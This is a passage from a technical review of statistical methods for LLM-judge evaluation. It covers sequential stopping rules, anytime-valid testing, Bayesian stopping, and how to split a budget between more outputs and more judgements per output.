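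The small LLaMA-3-8B judge in Tiwari's study was cheap to run and nearly always repeated its score, so its price times variance would be close to zero. The rule would therefore choose it for nearly every output, although it scored far more generously than the human raters. Variance doesn't measure this bias, so an evaluator would have to check the judge against gold labels before using the rule.

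## Stopping once the verdict seems clear

If an evaluator plans to take 19 yes-or-no judgements of an output and the first ten are all yes, the other nine can't change the majority. An evaluator who keeps a running count can stop there. Sequential testing is used to decide when a single output has had enough judgements, whereas the methods in the last section are used to choose which output to judge next.

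Wald (1945), in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, set out the theory, which came from quality control in factories. Suppose a judge is right 70% of the time. If the output is acceptable, the judge says yes 70% of the time, and if it isn't, 30% of the time. After each vote, the evaluator calculates the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the votes so far are if the output is acceptable than if it isn't. Each yes multiplies this ratio by 7/3 and each no multiplies it by 3/7. A yes and a no cancel out, so only the lead matters:

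$$\text{likelihood ratio} = \left(\tfrac{7}{3}\right)^{\text{yes votes} - \text{no votes}}$$

Wald's test stops when the ratio rises above one limit or falls below another. For an error rate of at most α in each direction, the limits are (1 − α)/α and its inverse, or 19 and 1/19 for α = 5%. A lead of three votes gives a ratio of 12.7 and a lead of four gives 29.6, so the evaluator keeps asking until one verdict is four votes ahead.

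### The error rate and the number of votes

Let *D* be the number of correct votes minus the number of incorrect ones. It starts at zero, and each independent vote raises it by 1 with probability *p* or lowers it by 1 with probability 1 − *p*. The evaluator stops when *D* reaches *k* or −*k*. *D* is therefore a random walk between two barriers, like the net winnings of a gambler who plays until winning or losing a fixed sum.

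Take any sequence of votes that ends with the correct verdict *k* ahead. If it contains *w* wrong votes, it contains *w* + *k* right ones, and its probability is $p^{w+k}(1-p)^w$. Now reverse every vote. The wrong verdict ends up *k* ahead, and the probability is $(1-p)^{w+k}p^w$. The correct ending is more probable than its mirror image by a factor of $(p/(1-p))^k$, whatever *w* is. Every sequence has such a mirror image, and the walk is certain to end, so

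$$P(\text{wrong}) = \frac{(1-p)^k}{p^k+(1-p)^k}$$

For the number of votes *N*, note that each vote raises *D* by 2*p* − 1 on average. By a result known as Wald's identity, the average final value of *D* is therefore 2*p* − 1 times the average number of votes. That final value is either *k* or −*k*, which gives

$$E[N] = \frac{k\,\bigl(1-2P(\text{wrong})\bigr)}{2p-1}$$

or $k^2$ if *p* is exactly one half. With *p* = 0.7 and *k* = 4, the error rate is 0.0081/0.2482, or 3.3%, and the average number of votes is 4 × 0.935/0.4, or 9.3. A fixed majority needs 19 votes to get the error that low, since 17 votes still give 4.0%.

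| Lead required | Wrong, judge right 70% of the time | Average votes | Fixed majority needed for the same error | Wrong, judge right 40% of the time | Average votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.0% | 1.0 | 1 | 60.0% | 1.0 |
| 2 | 15.5% | 3.4 | 7 | 69.2% | 3.8 |
| 3 | 7.3% | 6.4 | 13 | 77.1% | 8.1 |
| 4 | 3.3% | 9.3 | 19 | 83.5% | 13.4 |
| 6 | 0.6% | 14.8 | 37 | 91.9% | 25.2 |

Wald and Wolfowitz (1948), in *Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test*, proved that no test with equal or lower error rates uses fewer observations on average than the sequential probability ratio test, whichever of the two hypotheses is true. For a continuous version of the problem, the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Sequential analysis* gives the saving over a fixed sample size as nearly half for error rates up to 3%, rising towards three quarters as the error rate approaches zero.

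The number of votes needed varies widely around the average. With a judge that is right 70% of the time and a required lead of four votes, a quarter of outputs need only four votes, but 7% need 20 or more, so evaluators with a budget usually want to cap the number of votes. *Sequential Consensus for Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (2026) applies Wald's test to decide when models debating a question have converged. If they haven't converged by a maximum number of rounds, it stops anyway and marks the result as best-effort. It treats successive scores as independent, which they aren't in practice. Judges on a panel often make the same errors too, and *Stopping and Routing LLM Judge Panels* (2026) uses a small labelled set to work out which further judges are worth calling.

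*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) applied the lead rule to the 20-disk Towers of Hanoi puzzle, which takes 1,048,575 moves. The model was producing answers instead of grading them. For each move, the system called GPT-4.1 mini repeatedly until one option was three votes ahead, and it finished the puzzle without a mistake. If each call has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong, a lead of two would leave a 65% chance of at least one wrong move in the puzzle, and a lead of three would reduce that to 0.1%.

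Those figures are calculated as if every move were equally easy. But the first two votes on a move were both wrong far more often than a uniform error rate would produce, so some moves were much harder than others. Answers that were too long or badly formatted tended to come from calls that had gone wrong early, so Meyerson and colleagues threw them away. This reduced the repeated errors, but one move still took 18 rounds of voting.

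### When the judge is usually wrong

The two right-hand columns of the table are for a hard output, on which the judge is right only 40% of the time. Waiting for a lead of four raises the chance of a wrong verdict from 60% with a single vote to about 84%. It also takes 13.4 votes on average, four more than when the judge is right 70% of the time. The number of votes doesn't show that the judge is usually wrong, because a judge who is right 60% of the time also takes 13.4 votes on average.

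Qian and colleagues' tailored rule stopped early where more measurements would have misled the search. The lead rule instead takes more judgements the closer the vote is, even when they make the verdict worse. The tailored rule relied on the sizes of the readings, which yes-or-no judgements don't provide.

In the earlier dataset, a judge is right 85% of the time on the easy half of the outputs and 40% of the time on the hard half. Stopping when one verdict leads by four votes takes 5.7 votes on average for the easy outputs and gets 99.9% of them right. But 70% of the votes go to the hard outputs, where the verdicts are mostly wrong. Overall accuracy is 58.2%, with an average of 9.6 votes per output, compared with 62.5% for a single vote and 63.0% for a fixed majority of nine.

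If *p* were the same for every output, a 9–5 verdict would be exactly as reliable as a 4–0 verdict, because the mirror-image argument holds for any number of wrong votes. In the mixed dataset, though, a long vote suggests that the output is hard. Verdicts reached at 4–0 are right 81% of the time, and those at 9–5 only 27%. An evaluator who knew the mixture would do better to reverse the late verdicts, but would need gold labels to learn it.

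A quick verdict can also be wrong. Peng and colleagues describe a rubric that required an assistant to write in Chinese. The judge, DeepSeek V4 Pro, passed a session in English because the user had written in English. A judge that substitutes its own rule in this way may well make the same mistake on most calls. GPT-OSS-120B was right only 10.5% of the time, on average, on its hard coding rubrics. With that accuracy on a single rubric, stopping at a lead of four would take about five votes and give the wrong verdict more than 99.9% of the time.

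### Why repeated checks inflate false positives

Wald's test needs an assumed accuracy for the judge, such as 70%. An evaluator who has no basis for assuming one might first test whether the judge favours either verdict on this output or is guessing. The usual tool is a p-value, the probability that a guessing judge would produce a split at least as lopsided as the one observed. Many researchers treat a p-value below 5% as evidence against guessing.

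If the evaluator fixes the number of votes at 20, a 15–5 split is significant at the 5% level, and a judge that guesses at random produces a split at least that lopsided 4.1% of the time. If the evaluator instead calculates the p-value after every vote and stops as soon as it falls below 5%, a 6–0 start is enough, and so is reaching 8–1, 10–2, 12–3, 13–4 or 15–5. The repeated checks raise the chance of a false positive from 3.1% after six votes to 5.5% after nine and 10.7% after 20. With no limit on the number of votes, it approaches 100%.

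Researchers call this p-hacking, and *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection* (2026) describes it as a major contributor to the reproducibility crisis in science. Asking for a few more judgements because the result is nearly clear has the same effect, even if the evaluator doesn't intend to cheat.

Anytime-valid methods control the false-positive rate however often the evaluator checks the results. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) explains them through a bettor who wagers against a hypothesis in a game that is fair if the hypothesis is true. Here the hypothesis is that the judge is guessing. The bettor starts with $1 and, before each vote, divides all the money they have between yes and no. The money on the side that matches the vote doubles, and the rest is lost.

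One simple strategy is to put a share (*y* + 1)/(*n* + 2) on yes after *y* yes votes out of *n*. The first bet is an even split, which gains nothing. If the first vote is yes, the bettor puts two thirds on yes next time and has $1.33 if it wins. After *n* votes, of which *y* are yes, the bettor has

$$W_n = \frac{2^n}{(n+1)\binom{n}{y}}$$

dollars. Against a guessing judge, no strategy makes money on average. Ville's inequality, which *Bayes, E-values and Testing* (2026) uses for this purpose, then limits the chance of ever reaching $20 to one in 20. The evaluator can therefore stop the first time the total reaches $20, and the false-positive rate is at most 5%. In general, *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) gives the stopping point as 1/α for a false-positive rate of α. Dividing 1 by the highest total so far gives a p-value that stays valid under constant checking,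 as *The Look-Elsewhere Effect in Searches for New Physics* (2026) notes.

This protection requires more votes. The bettor has $16 after seven identical votes and passes $20 only on the eighth, with $28.44, whereas six were enough for the ordinary p-value. A 15–5 split leaves the bettor with $3.22, and reaching $20 after 20 votes takes a split of at least 17–3. If a judge's votes split 70–30 throughout, the bettor reaches $20 after about 60 votes.

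The lead-of-four rule takes only 9.3 votes on average with a 70% judge because it is based on the assumption that the judge isn't guessing. If the judge is guessing, the rule still produces a verdict, after an average of 16 votes. *Anytime-valid testing with e-values and confirmatory adaptive designs* (2026) shows that the anytime-valid test is equivalent to Wald's test without the lower limit, so an evaluator can use it to reject the hypothesis that the judge is guessing but never to confirm it.

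The 5% limit applies to each output separately. If a judge guesses on each of 1,000 outputs, an average of up to 50 may reach $20, and an evaluator who selects those will think the judge has a real preference on them. A judge can also have a real preference for the wrong verdict.

### What the Bayesian principle guarantees

Bayesian methods start with a prior, a set of probabilities assigned before any votes, and update it to a posterior as votes arrive. *Sequential Sampling for Binary Classification* (2026), for example, describes a method that chooses which language model to ask next and stops when the posterior probability of either verdict reaches a target. According to the stopping-rule principle, the posterior depends only on the prior and the data, not on why the evaluator stopped.

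If the judge is right 70% of the time and the two verdicts are equally likely beforehand, a lead of four votes gives the leading verdict a posterior probability of 96.7%, whether it took four votes or 40. Among outputs that fit these assumptions, 96.7% of such verdicts are correct, whatever the stopping rule. But an evaluator who makes the same assumptions about the mixed dataset will also calculate 96.7% for every verdict, and only 58% of them will be right. Under the principle, the stopping rule doesn't affect the calculation, but a wrong prior can still make the result wrong.

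Stopping once the central 95% Bayesian interval for the rate of yes votes excludes one half doesn't keep false positives to 5% when the judge is guessing. If the evaluator considers every rate equally likely at first, five identical votes are enough to stop. A guessing judge produces them 6.25% of the time, so the false-positive rate is already above 5% at the first point where stopping is possible, and it rises with later checks. The intervals contain the true rate 95% of the time on average over the prior, but not when the true rate is exactly one half.

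A Bayes factor compares how well two hypotheses predicted the data. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* reports that stopping rules leave it unaffected only under specific conditions on the prior and the hypotheses, although people sometimes claim that this is always true. The bettor's total above, which is the Bayes factor for "every rate is equally likely" against "the rate is exactly one half", does control false positives. Stopping when it reaches 20 therefore gives both a Bayesian measure of evidence and a 5% limit on false positives.

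### optstop and precision-based stopping

Evaluators often want an estimate instead of a verdict, such as the share of tasks on which a system succeeds. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) presents optstop, a Python package from the UK AI Security Institute that stops sampling when the Bayesian interval for the estimate is narrower than a chosen width. The interval has 97% probability by default, and a width of 0.05 means the result is known to within 2.5 percentage points. A fallback rule can also end sampling if the interval stops narrowing before reaching the chosen width.

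The package applies this test both to repeated runs of one item and to a whole group of items, such as one model's results on one benchmark. The distinction matters because a precise estimate for a single item takes many runs. If a yes-or-no result is evenly split, narrowing the 97% interval to a width of 0.05 takes nearly 1,900 runs of that item.

Pilditch tested optstop in nine settings, covering three kinds of score at low, medium and high performance. Each setting had about 200 items and ten planned runs per item. Pilditch completed all the runs, then compared the full results with those from only the runs optstop would have kept. Optstop would have removed 57% to 97% of the runs, changing the final scores by 0.006 on average and 0.022 at most, on a scale from 0 to 1. Each run produced a new response, so the variation came from the tested model as well as the grading.

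The largest savings were on continuous scores, where optstop stopped after 54 to 142 runs out of 2,000. That is fewer than one run per item, so some items had not been run at all. Random order is therefore essential, because if the easy items came first, the interval could become narrow before optstop reached any hard ones. Inspect, the evaluation software that optstop plugs into, can shuffle the items but doesn't by default.

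The stopping decision can also be invalid if the tested model changes during the run or if earlier results determine which item comes next. An evaluator therefore can't simply combine optstop with the adaptive allocation methods of the last section. When scores are close to 0% or 100%, the intervals may also be too narrow or in the wrong place. If the estimated success rate is below 1%, optstop multiplies the interval's width by five before checking it, which gives rare successes more time to appear.

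Narrow intervals can be inaccurate even away from those extremes. In Pilditch's simulations with moderate differences between items, intervals meant to contain the true value 94% of the time did so only about 80%. Pilditch relies on the stopping-rule principle only for groups of items. For single items, optstop adjusts the prior to the data as they arrive, so the principle doesn't strictly apply, although the prior's influence fades with more runs.

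### Deciding how many gold labels to collect

Gold labels usually require people, so evaluators have good reason to collect only as many as they need. In *Efficient MAP Estimation of LLM Judgment Performance with Prior Transfer*, Qu, Choi and colleagues (2025) apply adaptive stopping to the labelling. Their method, BetaConform, estimates how often a panel of model judges reaches the right majority verdict. It determines how many labelled outputs that estimate needs, but not how many judges to ask about each output.

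Qu and colleagues counted how many members of an 11-judge panel were right about each output. The counts had two peaks, near all wrong and near all right, whereas they would cluster around one value if every output were equally hard. The majority's error rate also stayed about the same as the panel grew, although a model with equally hard outputs predicts a steady fall. BetaConform therefore fits two overlapping distributions, one for easy outputs and one for hard ones.

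The stopping rule borrows from conformal prediction, a family of methods that uses past deviations to judge how far a new case might stray. It works as follows:

1. Label an output and count how many judges on the panel were right about it.
2. Measure how far each count so far lies from the expected count, and sort these distances.
3. Find the distance that a chosen share of them, such as 90%, does not exceed.
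4. Stop if the newest label has moved that distance by 0.03 or less. Otherwise label another output.

With their settings, Qu and colleagues calculate that this takes at least 56 labelled outputs. But the rule compares only the last two steps, so a single label that happens to change little could end the process. Fifty-six labels are also few for measuring accuracy directly. If the panel's majority is right 80% of the time, counting its correct verdicts on 56 outputs gives a 95% margin of error of about plus or minus ten percentage points. BetaConform is designed to reduce this error by using information from similar datasets that are already labelled. With only ten labelled outputs, its average error was 10.84%.

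## More outputs or more judgements per output

An evaluator comparing two systems has to decide how many outputs to grade and how many times to judge each one. A budget of 1,200 judgements could cover 1,200 outputs once each or 240 outputs five times each. In research on this trade-off, *N* is the number of outputs and *K* is the number of judgements per output, the same quantity as the sample size *m*. Most studies use the same *K* for every output, unlike ROBIN and similar methods, which divide judgements unequally. Even so, the recommended *K* ranges from 1 to more than 100.

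### The error of an average score

A system's average score is uncertain for two reasons: its outputs differ in quality, and judgements of the same output differ from one another. Let $\tau^2$ be the variance in true quality between outputs, and $\sigma^2$ the variance of repeated judgements of one output, as before. If an evaluator draws *N* outputs at random and averages *K* independent judgements of each, the variance of the overall average is

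$$\frac{\tau^2+\sigma^2/K}{N}$$

More judgements per output reduce only the second term, while more outputs reduce both. If the budget is *B* judgements, then *N* = *B*/*K*, and the variance becomes

$$\frac{K\tau^2+\sigma^2}{B}$$

This rises with *K*, so one judgement per output is best whenever outputs differ in quality at all. The table shows the standard error for 1,200 judgements when the standard deviation between outputs is 1.2 points.

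| *K* | Outputs | Steady judge (σ = 0.6) | Noisy judge (σ = 1.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,200 | 0.039 | 0.049 |
| 2 | 600 | 0.052 | 0.060 |
| 3 | 400 | 0.062 | 0.069 |
| 5 | 240 | 0.079 | 0.085 |
| 10 | 120 | 0.111 | 0.115 |

A noisier judge makes every row worse but doesn't change the best choice. The result also holds when two systems answer the same prompts and the evaluator averages the differences between their scores. In that case $\tau^2$ is the variance of the true differences across prompts, and $2\sigma^2$ replaces $\sigma^2$.

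If the evaluator cares only about a particular set of outputs and can judge all of them, the first term disappears and the variance is $\sigma^2/(NK)$. The only way to reduce it is then to judge those outputs again.

Outputs may also cost money. If each output costs $c_o$ to obtain and each judgement costs $c_j$, a budget of *B* dollars pays for $N = B/(c_o+Kc_j)$ outputs. Substituting this into the variance and multiplying out gives

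$$\frac{1}{B}\left(\tau^2c_o+\sigma^2c_j+K\tau^2c_j+\frac{\sigma^2c_o}{K}\right)$$

Only the last two terms depend on *K*. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, which happens at

$$K^*=\frac{\sigma}{\tau}\sqrt{\frac{c_o}{c_j}}$$

*K* must be a whole number, and going from *K* to *K* + 1 judgements helps only if $c_o/c_j$ is greater than $K(K+1)\tau^2/\sigma^2$. For the steady judge in the table, a second judgement is worthwhile only if an output costs more than eight times as much as a judgement.

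A chatbot's answer rarely costs that much, but a long session by an AI agent might. If a session costs $2 and a model judge costs one cent per judgement, $K^*$ is about 7. With $1,000 to spend, though, going from one judgement per session to seven only reduces the standard error from 0.060 to 0.056. For the noisy judge, $K^*$ is about 14, and going from one judgement to 14 reduces the standard error from 0.076 to 0.057. If a person charges $5 to judge the same session, one judgement is best for either level of noise.

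### Ranking systems with one judgement per output

*Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (Riley, Deutsch and colleagues, 2024) tested this directly with human raters of machine translation. The study used 181 English documents, translated into German by 15 systems and into Chinese by 13. Three professional translators marked the errors in every translation, and a formula turned the errors into scores. The researchers simulated smaller studies by drawing subsets of these ratings. They measured how often a repeat study put the systems in the same order wherever the first study had found a significant difference.

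As the variance formula predicts, one rating on each of *n* documents consistently gave more stable rankings than two ratings on each of *n*/2 documents. However, the researchers compared only one rating with two and used expert raters. They warn that the better choice depends on whether raters or documents add more noise.

How the translations were assigned to raters also mattered. Rankings for German were about twice as stable when the same person rated every system's translation of a document as when the researchers assigned translations without grouping. When one person rates them all, a harsh rater lowers every system's score on that document, so much of the harshness cancels out in the comparison.

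Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Don't Label Twice*, proved a similar result for yes-or-no labels used as an answer key to find which of two classifiers is more accurate. With a large enough budget, labelling more items once each is more likely to identify the better classifier than the usual practice of labelling fewer items several times and taking the majority label. They also checked more than four billion combinations of settings numerically and found no exception at smaller budgets.

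For example, suppose one classifier is right 85% of the time and another 80%, each label is right 75% of the time, and all the errors are independent. With 1,500 labels in total, the evaluator identifies the better classifier about 96% of the time using one label per item, 92% using a majority vote of three labels per item, and 89% using a majority vote of five.

The majority of three labels is right 84% of the time, compared with 75% for a single label, which makes the better classifier's expected lead 1.375 times as large. But there are only a third as many items, so the random error in that lead is $\sqrt3$ (about 1.73) times as large. With three labels per item, the lead grows by a factor of at most 1.5, however noisy the labels are.

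Dorner and Hardt list several exceptions, including when unlabelled items are costly, as in the calculation above, and when the evaluator wants to know the classifiers' actual accuracy. In the example, single labels would give the two classifiers apparent accuracies of 67.5% and 65%, which are in the right order but far too low.

A third exception arises when label errors favour the worse classifier, which could happen if its developers trained it on part of the test set. With single labels, the worse classifier may then rank first, and adding more items would make that ranking more certain. Majority votes can correct the ranking by removing most of the label errors. The theorem also assumes that labels are right more than half the time on every item, so it doesn't cover hard outputs on which a judge is usually wrong.

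### Why distances need more judgements

The results so far concern average scores and accuracy. Some evaluators instead measure how closely a model reproduces human ratings, such as when testing a model that rates comments for toxicity. A common measure is the mean absolute error, the average distance between the model's score for each item and the average human rating. Random error in an average score can cancel out across items, but distances are never negative, so random error inflates their average.

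Take a perfect model whose scores for each item come from the same distribution as the human ratings. Its true distance from the human average is zero. But if the evaluator averages *K* scores and *K* ratings for each item, and both are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the expected distance is

$$\frac{2\sigma}{\sqrt{\pi K}}\approx\frac{1.13\,\sigma}{\sqrt K}$$

The table compares that model with a flawed one whose average score on each item is too high or too low by a random amount of up to 0.1 on a 0-to-1 scale. It uses σ = 0.2 and a budget of 2,500 human ratings. The last column divides the expected gap between the models by its standard error.

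| *K* | Items | Distance, perfect model | Distance, flawed model | Gap in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,500 | 0.226 | 0.230 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 500 | 0.101 | 0.111 | 2.2 |
| 25 | 100 | 0.045 | 0.066 | 3.7 |
| 100 | 25 | 0.023 | 0.054 | 4.1 |
| 500 | 5 | 0.010 | 0.051 | 2.9 |

With one rating per item, noise makes the two distances almost equal. As *K* grows, the perfect model's distance falls towards zero and the flawed model's falls towards its true value of 0.05. With 500 ratings per item, the distances are accurate, but five items are too few for a reliable average.

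Homan, Korn and colleagues simulated this kind of comparison in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024), using seven datasets of human ratings, mostly of offensive or abusive text. They concluded that 5 to 10 ratings per item are too few for many common measures. With 1,000 items, detecting a significant difference in mean absolute error took at least 25 ratings per item, or 25,000 in total.

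Rating fewer items more times each could greatly reduce the total number of ratings needed. For toxicity ratings and a flaw of up to 0.1, 2,000 ratings were enough if the evaluator collected 100 for each of 20 comments. Halving the flaw raised the requirement to 10,000 ratings, again with 100 per comment.

They also counted wins, the share of items on which one model is closer than the other to the human average. They concluded that this measure works better with more items and fewer ratings per item, because measuring a distance more precisely often doesn't change which model is closer. Their detailed results only partly support this. For flaws of up to 0.1, the best *K* for counting wins was 100 on six of the seven datasets, the same as for mean absolute error. For flaws of up to 0.2, it fell to between 1 and 50, while the best *K* for mean absolute error was 50 or 100 on six datasets.

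### Why a distribution needs more than one label

People may disagree about an item for good reason, and some evaluators want a model to reproduce the whole spread of people's answers. One measure of the mismatch is total variation. For each possible answer, take the absolute difference between the share of people who give it and the share of the model's responses that give it, then add up these differences. The total is 0 if the shares match and 2 if the people and the model have no answers in common.

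Suppose 70% of people call a comment toxic. One model calls it toxic 70% of the time, and another always does, so their true distances from the human answers are 0 and 0.6. If the evaluator collects one human label and one response from each model, the first model disagrees with the label 42% of the time and the second 30%. Their expected distances are then 0.84 and 0.60, so the perfect model looks worse. With this reversed comparison, testing more comments of the same kind would make the evaluator more confident in the wrong model. With three labels and three responses from each model, the expected distances are 0.56 and 0.60, which puts the models in the right order. With 100 of each, they are about 0.10 and 0.60.

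In *Forest vs Tree*, Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) compared measures across five sets of human labels, with *K* from 1 to 500. They simulated a perfect model and a flawed one that mixed 30% noise into its answers, then looked for the smallest budget at which the two differed significantly. They measured accuracy by comparing the most common human answer with the model's most common answer.

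| Labels | Accuracy: budget | Accuracy: best *K* | Total variation: budget | Total variation: best *K* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity of comments | 2,500 | 1 | 1,000 | 120 |
| Safety of chatbot conversations (DICES) | 1,000 | 1 | 500 | 80 |
| Offensiveness, raters from 21 countries (D3code) | 2,500 | 2 | 1,000 | 140 |
| Job tweets, five possible answers | 250 | 1 | 250 | 40 |
| Job tweets, twelve possible answers | 500 | 100 | 250 | 240 |

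The best *K* was 1 or 2 for accuracy on four of the five sets, but at least 40 for total variation on all five. This fits the two calculations above, and it shows that the best design for the same labels can differ greatly depending on the metric.

A second result makes the case for large *K* look weaker. With 2,500 labels on the toxicity data and 20% noise, this is how often the perfect model scored strictly better than the flawed one:

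| *K* | 1 | 5 | 10 | 25 | 50 | 100 | 250 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 86% | 70% | 65% | 56% | 48% | 41% | 23% |
| Total variation | 86% | 78% | 77% | 77% | 80% | 82% | 87% |

The first column is the same for both measures because total variation with one label and one response only records whether the two agree. Increasing *K* made accuracy much worse at picking the perfect model, partly because ties are common with only ten comments. Total variation also got worse at first, and at *K* = 250 it was only about one percentage point better than at *K* = 1.

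### What the simulations assume

The studies whose results favour many judgements per output simulate a flaw that affects every item. In Homan and colleagues' simulation, the flawed model's scores are too high on some items and too low on others, and the errors average to zero. Its average score is therefore the same as the perfect model's, so comparing averages cannot distinguish the two at any *N* or *K*. If the flawed model instead scored every item 0.05 too low, the averages in the earlier example would differ by about nine standard errors with one score per item. The choice of flaw therefore favours measures that need a large *K*.

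It also makes very small sets of items look sufficient. The best design for total variation on the toxicity data uses about eight comments, and the one for tweets with twelve possible answers uses a single tweet. Such small sets can work when every item reveals the flaw. But if a real system failed on one output in 50, a test of 20 outputs would miss the failure 67% of the time.

The distribution that Pandita and colleagues fitted to the twelve-answer tweet set makes all the tweets nearly identical. The most common answer has a share of about 27% on every tweet, with a standard deviation of only 0.4 percentage points. This makes $\tau^2$ in the variance formula almost zero, so the simulation barely penalizes using few tweets. Real tweets surely differ more, so the best *K* of 100 for accuracy on this set is weak evidence against the general pattern.

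Even for a single measure, the best *K* depends on the evaluator's goal. For total variation, *Forest vs Tree* found the smallest p-values at *K* of 40 to 240, but the narrowest confidence intervals at *K* of 1 to 8. Those narrow intervals are less useful than they seem, because the estimated distance is inflated when there are few labels per output.

*Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026), a later study by some of the same researchers, also models who gave each rating. It resamples real ratings in two ways. One draws raters separately for each item, and the other keeps the same raters across items, so that a harsh rater is harsh throughout.

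Keeping the same raters made significant differences harder to detect. For mean absolute error, the best *K* rose from 40 to 100 on DICES and from 9 to 20 on the toxicity data. For accuracy on the toxicity data, the best *K* stayed at 1, but the budget rose from 500 to 2,500 ratings.

An extra term in the variance explains much of this. If the same *K* raters judge every output, and their severity has variance $\rho^2$, the variance of the average score is

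$$\frac{\tau^2+\sigma^2/K}{N}+\frac{\rho^2}{K}$$

More outputs don't reduce the last term. If one rater with a typical severity error of 0.5 points grades everything, the average will typically be off by at least 0.5 points, even with a million outputs. An evaluator can reduce this error by spreading the outputs among many raters, which divides $\rho^2$ by the total number of judgements if each rater judges only one output. When the same raters judge both systems, as in the translation study, their severity cancels out of the comparison. Severity doesn't cancel in Pandita and colleagues' simulation, which draws different raters for the human answers and the models' answers.

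The new simulation also changed results that don't depend on tracking raters. On DICES, the best *K* for accuracy was 40 with both ways of drawing raters, compared with 1 in *Forest vs Tree*. On D3code, it was 100 instead of 2. Both studies used the same labels, measure and nominal amount of noise, but the new one resampled real ratings and changed 30% of the flawed model's responses at random. The recommendation to use one label for accuracy is therefore less secure on these two datasets than the earlier results suggest.

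| Study | Evidence | Measure | Best *K* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Riley and colleagues | Expert ratings of translations | Stability of rankings by average score | 1 (compared with 2) |
| Dorner and Hardt | Proof for yes-or-no labels | Picking the more accurate classifier | 1 |
| Homan and colleagues | Simulations from seven datasets, flaws up to 0.1 | Mean absolute error | 100 on six datasets, 10 on one |
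| Pandita and colleagues, *Forest vs Tree* | Simulations from five sets of labels | Accuracy | 1 or 2 on four sets, 100 on one |
| The same study | The same simulations | Total variation | 40 to 240 |
| Pandita and colleagues, same raters across items | Resampled ratings, DICES and toxicity | Accuracy | 40 and 1 |
| The same study | The same ratings | Mean absolute error | 100 and 20 |

Most of the conflict comes from the choice of measure. The remaining differences in accuracy come from how the simulations generate raters, items and flaws. Experiments with real systems could settle how much those choices matter, but they would need many ratings of many outputs. Pandita and colleagues say they could not afford to collect enough data to check their simulations.

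### Labels that depend on a threshold

Sometimes the evaluator needs to label each item, for example as harmful if at least half of raters would call it harmful. Adding more items doesn't make any one item's label more reliable, so the evaluator needs a large *K* whatever the value of *N*.

*Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (Chakma, Sakib and colleagues, 2026) measured how many repetitions are needed in a related problem. Developers who train models on mathematics questions often label a question as hard if the model solves it at most 10% of the time. Here the repetitions are attempts at the question instead of judgements, but the statistics are the same.

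The researchers labelled 1,023 questions twice with the same small model and compared the two sets of hard questions. Their measure of agreement divides the number of questions in both sets by the number in at least one. They also built a statistical model that predicts agreement from the number of attempts:

| Attempts per question | 8 | 16 | 40 | 128 | 242 | 2,111 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
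| Predicted agreement | 0.63 | 0.73 | about 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.95 |

The predictions for 40 and 64 attempts were fixed before the data were collected. Measured agreement was 0.85 at 40 attempts and 0.87 at 64, slightly higher than the predicted 0.81 and 0.84 but within the stated margins. The last two columns are projections beyond the data used to fit the model.

Progress is slow because some questions lie very close to the threshold. If the model's true success rate on a question is 9%, it takes about 3,300 attempts for the difference from 10% to reach two standard errors. The number of attempts needed therefore depends on how many questions are near the threshold, so these figures don't transfer directly to another dataset. A few extra attempts can also reduce agreement, because the cutoff has to be a whole number of successes. With 19 attempts, a question counts as hard if it has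 at most one success (5.3%), but with 20 it can have two (10%).

Pooling the attempts also works better than splitting them into separate verdicts. Chakma and colleagues found agreement of 0.88 when they used 128 attempts together, but only 0.79 when they split the attempts into four groups of 32 and required every group to label the question hard. An evaluator with several rounds of judgements should likewise combine them before applying a threshold.

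### How many graders evaluators use

Most researchers use one to five raters per item, according to Korn and Welty's *Building better AI benchmarks* (2026). The datasets that Homan and colleagues used are typical. Three of the seven have five ratings per item, one has six and one has three. DICES is unusual, with 123 people rating each of its 350 conversations.

Korn and Welty argue that one, three or five raters are often too few and that reliable results often need more than ten. This is sound advice for measuring the range of human opinion. But for estimating an average score, the common choice of three to five judgements per output is usually too many, because spending the same money on new outputs would reduce the error more.

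Two 2026 evaluations used repeated scoring passes by model judges. *Zephyrus-R1*, the weather-report project, used three passes per judge. By the cost rule above, if σ were a fifth of τ, the third pass would be worthwhile only if a new weather report cost more than 150 times as much as a judgement. Repeated passes make more sense if the set of reports is fixed. *ListQA* used five passes, which showed how much its judge varied. That is a good reason to repeat some judgements, even though one pass was enough to rank the systems.

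Peng and colleagues recommend three to five votes for a different purpose, to get individual verdicts right. An evaluator who publishes a verdict on each output as well as a system average may reasonably choose a larger *K* than the average alone requires.

A pilot can provide estimates of $\sigma^2$ and $\tau^2$ for the variance formula. If two independent judgements of each pilot output differ by $d$, half the average of $d^2$ estimates $\sigma^2$. To estimate $\tau^2$, the evaluator subtracts half of $\sigma^2$ from the variance of the outputs' two-judgement averages. Dorner and Hardt also recommend starting with several labels on a small sample, mainly to find unclear instructions and items on which the labellers are biased. They advise collecting one label per item for the full test set once the instructions and the pool of labellers are settled.

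## Judges that make the same mistakes

Most of the formulas so far assume that the random errors in different judgements of an output are independent. If judges tend to overrate the same outputs, averaging their scores doesn't remove the error they share, however many judges the evaluator uses.

### The effective number of judges

Let ρ now stand for the correlation between the errors of any two judgements of the same output (in the last section it measured rater severity). It is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they always match. The variance of a sum of *m* errors contains *m* variances of $\sigma^2$ and $m(m-1)$ covariances of $\rho\sigma^2$. Dividing by $m^2$ gives the variance of the average:

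$$\frac{m\sigma^2+m(m-1)\rho\sigma^2}{m^2}=\rho\sigma^2+\frac{(1-\rho)\sigma^2}{m}$$

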